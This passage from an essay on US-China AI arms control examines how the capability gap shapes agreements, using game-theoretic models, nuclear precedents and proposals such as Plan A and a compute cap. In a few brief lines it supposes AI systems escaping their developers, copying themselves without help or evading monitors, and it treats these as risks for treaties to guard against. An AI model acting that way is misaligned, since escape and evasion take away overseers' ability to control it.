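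Gray was partly right. The deepest arms cuts came after Soviet policy had softened, and Jervis concedes that political conflicts cause most wars. But the hotline, the partial test ban and SALT I were useful agreements between states that were still preparing to fight each other.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Any lesson for AI also has to hold despite the differences between the technologies. Governments owned the nuclear arsenals, but private companies build the leading AI systems, so a government can keep to a limit only if it can control its own companies. Hatz also found that researchers often point to the lack of agreement about the danger of AI. The danger of nuclear weapons was clear by 1946, because everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

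AI also spreads by copying. A spy who stole a warhead design still needed uranium or plutonium to build it, but someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run the model on suitable computers at once. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's warning that even security as tight as the wartime bomb laboratory's would leave rival teams close behind. A lead in AI may therefore be harder to settle than a lead in bombs. Controls on chips could help because chips are physical objects, but chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them does little once a developer has released a model's weights.

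Finally, there is no agreed way to measure strength in AI. SALT negotiators could at least count missile silos, whereas China's lag in AI is months if measured by models but years if measured by chips. Two governments that use different measures may disagree about whether either has a settled lead, which makes it hard to know when to stop waiting for one.

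## How the size of the gap changes the bargain

In the historical cases, the balance, the technology and the politics usually changed together, so their effects are hard to separate. With a formal model, researchers can change one of these at a time. Such models show which assumptions make a wider gap between rivals helpful and which make it harmful, though they don't predict what governments will do.

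### How an expected shift in power destroys a bargain

War is expensive, so two states that fight could both have done better by agreeing beforehand to the likely result. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gave two reasons why rational governments sometimes miss such deals. They hide how strong and determined they are, or they face a commitment problem, meaning they cannot make a believable promise about what they will do later.

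In an example with invented numbers, states A and B dispute something worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight, each loses 10, and the winner gets the full 100 a year from then on. A has an 80 per cent chance of winning this year but only a 20 per cent chance next year, because B will have new weapons by then.

If A fights now, it can expect 150 (80 per cent of 200, less 10) and B can expect 30. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 80 and B 20 each year, for totals of 160 and 40. But next year B could expect 70 from a war, so it would refuse to take less than 70, leaving A with 30 at most. Even if B gave up the whole 100 this year, A would get only 130 in total, which is less than it can expect from fighting now, so A fights.

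B's growing strength leads to war only if the shift is large enough and B can't bind itself to go on accepting 20. If A's chance fell only to 60 per cent, A could get up to 170 through bargaining and would have no reason to fight.

The bargain doesn't need a leader either. If each state had an even chance of winning in both years, an equal split would give each 100, compared with 90 from fighting now. For this problem, settled parity works as well as a settled lead, whereas power transition theory favours preponderance.

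In AI, the state that expects to grow stronger may be the one already ahead. If a country is close to building AI far beyond human ability, its rival has to judge whether that country will keep its promises afterwards. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this problem adds to a significant risk of war before any state has such a system.

An agreement can also solve the problem by preventing the shift. If B gives up its new weapons and A can verify this, A's chance of winning stays at 80 per cent and the original deal holds in both years.

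### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is checking whether a rival is arming. Earlier theorists had explained arms races with little role for inspection. Robert Powell, for example, showed in 1993 that states may arm, or go to war to stop a rival from arming, because arming is costly and shifts power. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state can reveal whether it is arming by letting its rival look, and they ask why states so often refuse.

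In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other wants to detect it. The chance of detection depends on how much access the first state allows, and it has to be high enough to make cheating unattractive. But inspectors also learn about the host's other forces, and with enough access the inspecting state might do better by attacking or building up its own weapons than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating takes a 60 per cent chance of detection, but the access needed for anything above 50 per cent is unsafe for the host, no level of inspection will work.

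If inspection revealed whether the host was cheating and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. A state whose rival cheated would be no worse off than if it had never signed, and both states would save the cost of an arms race as long as they complied.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count, but they did not limit armies or air forces. Britain opposed the inspections that wider limits would have needed because it feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" and that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise of protection. In the 1990s, Iraq had ended its weapons programmes but still kept inspectors away from Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service. The United States was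 trying to overthrow him, and inspectors could have learned how he was guarded.

Better-designed inspections can ease the problem, as they did in the talks that led to the 1987 ban on ground-based missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor outside a missile plant that could identify a banned missile without revealing details of the permitted ones.

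This model does not include the size of the gap, but the British case suggests how it might matter. A state that is weaker than its rivals believe has more to lose from inspection, as Khrushchev did when he had only a few missiles. A large lead can therefore make the weaker side tolerate less inspection.

Other conditions may matter more than the gap. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how hard it is to limit a technology's military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book on arms control argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make an agreement possible. Jervis's account of the Gorbachev years is similar.

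### Sharing technology to prevent a race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a different kind of agreement, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear power. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

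A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why both limits can exist. Let *V* be the value of winning the race and *q* the laggard's chance of winning it. Let *r* be what a race would cost each side in money and accidents, and let *s* be the value of the shared technology, which the laggard gains and the leader loses. The laggard accepts if *s* is at least *qV* − *r*, its expected gain from racing. The leader makes the offer if *s* is no more than *qV* + *r*, its expected loss from a race. Both agree when

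(*s* − *r*)/*V* ≤ *q* ≤ (*s* + *r*)/*V*.

If winning is worth 100, the race costs each side 10 and the shared technology is worth 20, a deal is possible when the laggard's chance of winning is between 10 and 30 per cent. At 50 per cent the laggard would rather race, and at 5 per cent the leader would rather keep its technology. The range widens if both sides think the race is more dangerous. If they put its cost at 20 each, the leader will share however far behind its rival is, and the laggard will accept as long as its chance is no more than 40 per cent.

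The calculation assumes a fixed package. The two sides could find a deal at any gap if the leader could offer exactly the right amount and the laggard could rely on receiving it, but the laggard cannalways count on the leader to keep its promise. If the leader pays its rival not to race, then as the leader moves further ahead, the rival's threat to start racing again weakens and the leader has less reason to keep paying. A rival that foresees this will refuse the money. Stafford and Trager argue that sharing technology can work where payment fails because it keeps the laggard capable of racing if the leader breaks its promise. They also find that such a deal doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

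Many states accepted a similar exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States refused to help China with nuclear weapon locks, which resembles the case in which the gap is too large, although China was not offering to give up anything in return. In AI the gap may be too small. Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject any agreement that leaves it permanently second, as a laggard would if it thought it had a good chance of winning.

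### When a close race is more dangerous

Two other models describe how dangerous a race becomes when the rivals have no agreement. In both, a state can improve its chances of winning by taking less care over safety, and an accident harms everyone.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that the effect of the gap depends on how hostile the rivals are. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits and uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so a closer race is more dangerous. But a very hostile laggard that is only slightly behind may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand. The danger then falls if it catches up, because it can compete without taking such a large risk.

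If the United States and China are very hostile and China is only slightly behind, a somewhat larger American lead could make China more reckless. The lead would reduce the danger only once it was large enough to leave China little chance of winning.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, ask whether rivals are safer when they know each other's position. In their model, a state's performance in the race is its research capability minus the effort it puts into safety. If one state's performance is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

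1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.5, the chance is 62 per cent when *m* is 1 and 95 per cent when *m* is 6.

Rivals that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while rivals that learn they are close cut back on safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually stronger, so it is safer for both states' positions to be public than for each state to know only its own. The result reverses when small leads are very decisive, which in their main illustration happens when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, is about 6.

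In the extreme case, where any lead guarantees victory, the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/η if both positions are public. Here Δ is the gap in capability, and η is how much each state minds losing, on a scale from 0 to 1. If η is 0.9, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent at a gap of 0.09 and 50 per cent at a gap of 0.45. The leader takes no risks if the gap is 0.9 or more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases.

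| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals know the gap** | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |
| **Rivals do not know the gap** | South African bomb programme: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |

The cases fit the model only loosely. South Africa was not racing a rival of similar ability, so it might have avoided a race even if everyone had known about its bombs. The missile race fits better. Khrushchev's boasts were meant to persuade Americans that they could not catch up, but because they had no proof of how many missiles he had, the boasts encouraged them to build more.

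AI most resembles the space race, because public tests show that the best Chinese models are only months behind. Neither side knows exactly what the other has yet to release. If a lead of a few months could decide the contest, better information about a narrow gap might make both countries more reckless. Inspectors who confirm that a rival is obeying a limit may also learn that it is very close behind, a risk of openness that Coe and Vaynman leave out.

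Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a version in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. The more the loser's safety matters, the less each side invests in its own safety, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. This version fits AI well, since a dangerous system could escape from the company in second place as easily as from the leader.

### Why time runs out on a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the course of an agreement under which two countries stop improving their most advanced AI but continue safety research. Each would gain if both kept the agreement, but could gain more by advancing in secret. The agreement therefore depends on the response window, the time a country has to act after its rival starts to cheat.

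The follower begins six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. It progresses through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying accounts for 81 per cent of its progress at the start. As the gap closes, there is less to copy, so the follower slows down.

The 12-month catch-up time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year if the models stay the same. A follower that starts cheating later has more computing power, so it catches up sooner. If it starts after two years, it needs only 5.74 months, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

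Monitoring has to make cheating unprofitable within that time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and its rival does not respond. If its rival catches it in time, the rival restarts its own programme and the cheater gets the racing payoff of 1.0. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is just enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying.

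Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of exposure within the window is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is 0.383. If the window is half as long, *m* must therefore double to keep the same chance of exposure.

In Gan's model, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the difference in payoff between complying and racing, so *m* can be no higher than about 0.056. At that level, the window has to be at least 6.89 months.

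| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

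Better terms can make the agreement last longer. Suppose the follower also promises to do as much safety research as the leader, and the leader can verify this. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe under a three-year pause by about a third. That makes cooperation more valuable, so the two countries will pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. The agreement then holds until month 25.5.

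| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

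A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, even if it started six months behind and copied nothing. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The agreement could still begin if monitoring cost half as much, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough.

If the two countries also have equally good models, whichever cheats takes the lead at once. Whether an agreement holds then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. The agreement never holds if a country needs only six months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, but it lasts until month 12.4 if the country needs 12 months.

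### Which results depend on Gan's assumptions

The window shrinks because computing power keeps growing during a pause while the models stay the same. This happens in every version where the countries have any time to respond. If the agreement also stopped the growth of computing power, the window would no longer shrink for this reason.

The dates are much less certain. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, whose own plan includes a five-year pause, and fitted the follower's research and copying speeds to them. The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are also assumptions, and Gan says the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. Month 18.9 therefore comes from one worked example and is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

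The lag may already be shorter than six months. In Raschka's comparison, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American ones. In the simplest version of Gan's model, a follower that relies on copying to the same extent needs about twice its lag to catch up. A three-month lag would therefore give a window of about six months, which is too short for the agreement to begin at the assumed monitoring cost. The real lag may be longer, however, because the comparison leaves out unreleased American models.

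Gan also assumes that a follower wins something important as soon as it passes the leader's paused models. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day does pass them, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the most advanced stage first, in month 39.6. If only reaching that stage first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating, and the 18.9-month limit doesn't apply.

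A further assumption is that a country will restart its programme when it catches its rival cheating. If governments believed a race carried an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's main scenario, the leader would prefer to keep waiting, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause would make a race less deadly and the threat believable after 6.1 months, so the agreement would hold only from then until month 10.4. A greater shared danger makes both countries want an agreement more, but it can also make one harder to enforce.

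Finally, Gan's cost of monitoring covers money and equipment but not the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman raise. Two countries might therefore be able to afford enough inspection and still consider it too revealing.

### What the models imply about timing

The models disagree about which gap is best, partly because they describe different situations.

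| Model | What the rivals do | Gap that helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Fearon | Divide something they both want | Any gap that both expect to last |
| Stafford and Trager | The laggard stops in return for technology | Neither too large nor too small |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Race without an agreement | A very large gap or, if they are very hostile, possibly none |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Race without an agreement | A large gap that both know about |
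| Gan | Both stop | A longer lag, with the follower short of computing power |

Gan's model supports the lead-first view. The longer a rival would take to catch up, the more time the leader has to respond to cheating. Measures that widen the lead can provide some of that time. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3. Better protection against theft might therefore help more than tighter limits on chips, although Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost.

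In Gan's model, the leader needs only enough time to respond, not a settled victory. Gan also assumes that the leader gains the same amount from cooperation however far ahead it is. In Stafford and Trager's model, by contrast, a leader that is too far ahead loses its reason to make a deal. Gan's results change in a similar way if a longer lead also makes the leader more likely to win a race. If the leader expects 60 per cent of the control over the outcome instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.9.

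The mid-contest view has the opposite difficulty. Two countries that think they are level have the strongest reason to insure against losing, but in Gan's model they also have the least time to respond if the other cheats. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a close race is especially dangerous when small leads are decisive. Countries in a close race may therefore need an agreement most and also find it hardest to keep.

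Together, the models support negotiating while one side has a moderate lead. The follower is then close enough that the leader wants a deal, but far enough behind that the leader has time to respond. The United States and China may be in roughly this position now, with China months behind in AI models and further behind in chips. If China catches up in computing power, American leaders could want an agreement more but be less able to enforce it. Waiting would still make sense if cheaper monitoring were on the way, since halving its cost adds more time in Gan's example than matched safety research does.

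## Which AI safety agreements can come early and which cannot

A pause in AI development works only if each side would have time to respond when the other cheated. Most other safety agreements don't need that time, because breaking them would not win the race. How much is lost by waiting for a settled lead therefore depends on the kind of agreement. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) made a similar distinction in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, judging a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks possible.

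### Incident warnings and crisis channels

An incident channel requires each government to tell its rival when something has gone wrong and to keep someone ready to answer. A warning can be useful without revealing much. If American AI agents were attacking Chinese servers, Beijing would need to know which flaw they were exploiting and how to block them, but not how their developer had trained them.

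Neither side can check that the other reports everything. This is tolerable, because a government that receives half the warnings is better off than one that receives none, as long as it keeps up its own monitoring.

Much of the early work is deciding what to report. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could start by agreeing on what counts as an AI incident. They would then have to settle how serious an incident must be to be reported, what information to share and who should receive it. Public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep to themselves. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that President Trump's AI task force ordered work on incident reporting at its first meeting, a few weeks after the two countries announced their channel.

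Waiting for a settled lead does only harm here. A warning doesn't change who is ahead, and an accident could happen at any time.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Sharing safeguards and doing joint research are harder to judge, because both pass on knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of technical work against four risks: cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage.

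| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if the tools only confirm known facts | Possible, for example about chips and data-centre security | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
| Written protocols and best practices | Unlikely | Minimal | Little, unless they are very detailed | None directly, but states may push standards that favour them |
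| Shared infrastructure | Possible, but probably a small effect | Possible, but partners might notice | Depends on what it builds on | Considerable, since computing power has many uses |
| Evaluations | Indirect at most | Possible, through methods that bring out a model's best performance | High for cyberattacks, low for false or biased content | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

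They judge verification research and protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise rivals to avoid any of the four. These are expert judgements, not measurements. The capability gap matters most for the second risk, because a rival that is already level has no need to catch up.

### Sharing safeguards and tests

To share a safeguard, one power must disclose knowledge and the other must trust that knowledge. Ding found that simple safeguards are much easier to share than complex ones, and AI evaluation includes both kinds.

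A test for dangerous abilities has to show the most a model can do, so testers look for ways to bring out its best performance. One early method, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their models. Sharing such a method with a rival therefore also gives the rival a way to improve its own AI. Bucknall and colleagues add that a numerical test of a dangerous ability gives a developer who wants that ability a target to aim for.

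Other parts of evaluation carry less risk. Inspect, from Britain's AI Safety Institute, and Project Moonshot, from a foundation in Singapore, are general testing software and probably expose no national secrets. Rivals could also compare how models behave in different languages, or how well monitoring systems catch a model that tries to evade them. Protocols are easier still, because officials could begin by comparing public documents. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments in 2024, and several Western developers have published their own safety frameworks.

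Model security is an awkward case. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint standards for protecting model weights without revealing either side's own defences. Both governments would like to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. But Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and security standards can't protect weights that anyone can download.

A government can't easily check whether its rival uses a safeguard it has shared, but this matters little if it gave up almost nothing by sharing it. Waiting makes sense mainly for tests that would help the rival improve its models. In a close race, a few months' advantage is a good reason to keep those tests private. But a settled lead might not make a government more willing to share them, since Washington refused to help China with locks for its nuclear weapons even when the US lead was overwhelming.

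### Joint research on verification

In verification research, engineers from both sides develop ways to confirm claims about AI, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Confirming a claim reveals less than an open-ended investigation does. For example, a tool that reports only whether a company used a particular dataset reveals less than one that works out what the dataset contained.

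The research still has risks. Engineers may need detailed knowledge of a chip to design a device that monitors it, and inspectors in a data centre would see its security systems. A partner could also hide a flaw in the tool and exploit that flaw later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds such a flaw.

Some promises will remain hard to check. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, finds that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices such as weapons faces severe political challenges. This is a problem for any commitment to keep humans involved in military decisions. Large data centres are easier to find and inspect than mobile devices.

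Delay probably hurts verification research most. The writer Scott Alexander contributed to Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, he estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. If work began only after a crisis had persuaded both governments to limit AI, they would have to trust each other or keep racing until the technology was ready.

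Even a government that intends to win the AI race before cooperating has reason to develop ways to verify a future treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a national project to build human-level AI include a team for this. Rival governments could each do much of the research alone, but both would trust a verification tool more if they had helped to build it.

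There is a danger that research becomes a substitute for an agreement, as some American officials seem to have hoped it would with nuclear testing in the 1980s.

### Plan A: a limit from 2029 to 2040

A limit on development requires the leader to stop using its advantage and the follower to stop trying to overtake. Plan A is an unusually detailed proposal for such a limit. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI 2040* as a year-by-year scenario and stress that it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

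1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence. They declare their computing infrastructure and temporarily stop training new models while they negotiate detailed rules.
2. Chipmakers send AI chips only to licensed data centres, which auditors from both countries can inspect.
3. In the early 2030s training resumes under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. Companies publish their research methods but not their model weights.
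4. In the mid-2030s the countries pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and use it to study how to make more powerful systems safe.
5. Development continues to superintelligence in 2040. If the safety problems remain unsolved, the pause can go on indefinitely.

The plan would reveal almost everything about how companies train AI, and it would deliberately let other companies and countries catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, discusses the costs in an interview summarised in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, or $50 million to $500 million for a $50 billion data centre.

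Secret projects are harder to rule out. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The time estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, the hidden chips could do as much after about six years as all the chips could do at the start. A member of the team writes in *Additional research for Plan A* that colleagues had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

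Publishing research could make this problem worse. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement warned that someone might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Defenders of the plan replied that it includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would not solve the problem either, because two governments that alone knew of such an algorithm could each run it without telling the other.

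Computing power would keep growing under the plan, and in Gan's model that growth shortens the response window. Kokotajlo addresses this by making sure each side can destroy the data centres its rival builds after the deal. In the scenario, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, and China builds its own in Canada, so that each could seize or destroy the other's without starting a world war.

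The scenario assumes that China agrees because it is behind and prefers an enforced tie to losing. An outside reader infers in *A short summary of AI 2040* that a treaty would be harder to reach if the United States lost its lead. Plan A therefore depends on an American lead, though not a settled one, which the United States gives up as part of the deal.

Washington may be harder to persuade than Beijing. The scenario simply assumes that American leaders choose wisely, and it predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies. During the Cold War, the superpowers rarely accepted a limit that would deprive them of an advantage they valued. The plan's designers give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks the chance of catastrophe would be about 15 per cent even if it did happen.

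### How a limit would end

Governments considering a limit will also want to know how it would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap, which members would raise in steps, on the computing power used to train a model. None of the treaties Finke surveys, including START I and the ABM Treaty, contains a specific test for whether it has achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses cover members that want to leave early.

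Finke uses four qualities to rate possible conditions for easing the cap. *Accuracy* is how well the condition tracks the real danger, and *verifiability* is how clearly members can tell that they have met it. *Sovereignty* is how much freedom each member keeps, and *precedent* is how well similar conditions have worked before.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
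| None, so all members must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a member withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and social preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

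Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead and writes that the incentives to join an agreement may be sensitive to this gap. With a larger gap, a leader that cares mainly about safety can accept a condition for ending the agreement that tracks safety more accurately, even if it is harder to verify. By the same logic, rivals that are nearly level should prefer a fixed date or another clear line, because whoever loses an argument about whether the danger has passed could also lose the race. A close race may therefore push governments towards the conditions that track safety least accurately.

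The gap also affects the incentive to leave. A follower has more to gain from quitting if it has added enough computing power during the agreement to catch up quickly. A leader that expects this may want to leave first. A fixed end date creates a similar problem, since developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing to expand.

Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, because a country outside the agreement might build a large data centre, and the fastest so far took about four months. A longer notice period would protect members better from each other but could keep them from responding to an outsider in time. If a follower could catch up six months after leaving, four months' notice would give the leader ten months' warning, and a year's notice would give it 18. A government that cheats in secret gives no notice, so a notice period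 can't replace monitoring.

Under Finke's full proposal, the cap would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for easing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it.

### Should limits wait for a larger lead?

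The best case for delay rests on leverage and time to respond. The United States can threaten to slow Chinese AI, as Goldstein and Salib recommend, and a longer lead would give it more time to react if China cheated. Early talks could also leak know-how, and an agreement could make the side that obeys it complacent, as American laboratories found when the Soviet Union ended the nuclear test moratorium.

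But leverage is only useful if a government bargains with it, and the American lead may shrink. The worry about leaks applies to joint testing of models much more than to a cap on computing power. The moratorium is a good argument for having verification before limits, which is different from waiting for a settled lead.

A government that waits for a settled lead may also never get one. It cannot see all its rival's unreleased models, and the rival may keep believing it can catch up. If one side did pull decisively ahead, it would probably do so by building a very powerful system, and would already have taken the risk that an agreement could have prevented. A winner that kept control of such a system would have little reason to bargain. The AI Futures Project expects that whoever wins the race won't have much of a lead and won't slow down alone.

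Negotiations also take time. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If talks on a limit began in January 2027 and took as long as SALT I, they would finish in the middle of 2029. His forecast could be wrong by many years, but a government that postpones talks until its lead is secure is relying on automation coming later than he expects.

### Staged agreements

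Governments can avoid part of this dispute by agreeing now on measurement and verification, and accepting limits only when a named event occurs. The ozone treaties followed a similar sequence. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to research but not to emissions cuts, which the Montreal Protocol added two years later. Finke thinks AI is moving too fast for a first stage without restrictions, and would impose the cap immediately, leaving only the conditions for easing it to be settled later.

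Other proposals are more gradual. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) propose postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades. They don't expect governments to adopt their treaty immediately, so they set out stages leading up to it. Kokotajlo would start with domestic measures, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to reserve 80 per cent of their computing power for serving customers, leaving 20 per cent for research.

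The event that triggers a limit should be visible to both sides and impossible for either to fake. A threshold based on computing power is relatively easy to measure, but it becomes a less reliable indicator of danger as algorithms improve. A threshold based on ability, such as whether a model can copy itself without help, indicates danger more directly, but the company that built the model would be the first to know it had been crossed and might not disclose it.

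An incident could be a more visible trigger, but Finke warns that someone might cause incidents on purpose to keep a limit in place. A lagging country might do the same to stop the leader. A government would also have less reason to report an accident if doing so would halt its own companies, so this trigger could damage the warning channel.

The two governments would also have to decide what happens to the gap between them once the event occurs. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when one of its models reaches the threshold. If both countries stop on the same day, the American lead stays at six months, and China would probably refuse. If each country stops when it reaches the threshold, China can catch up, as it could under Plan A's shared ceiling. The two governments can develop tests and monitoring devices without choosing between these rules, but they cannot agree on a trigger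 until they decide whether the United States keeps its lead.
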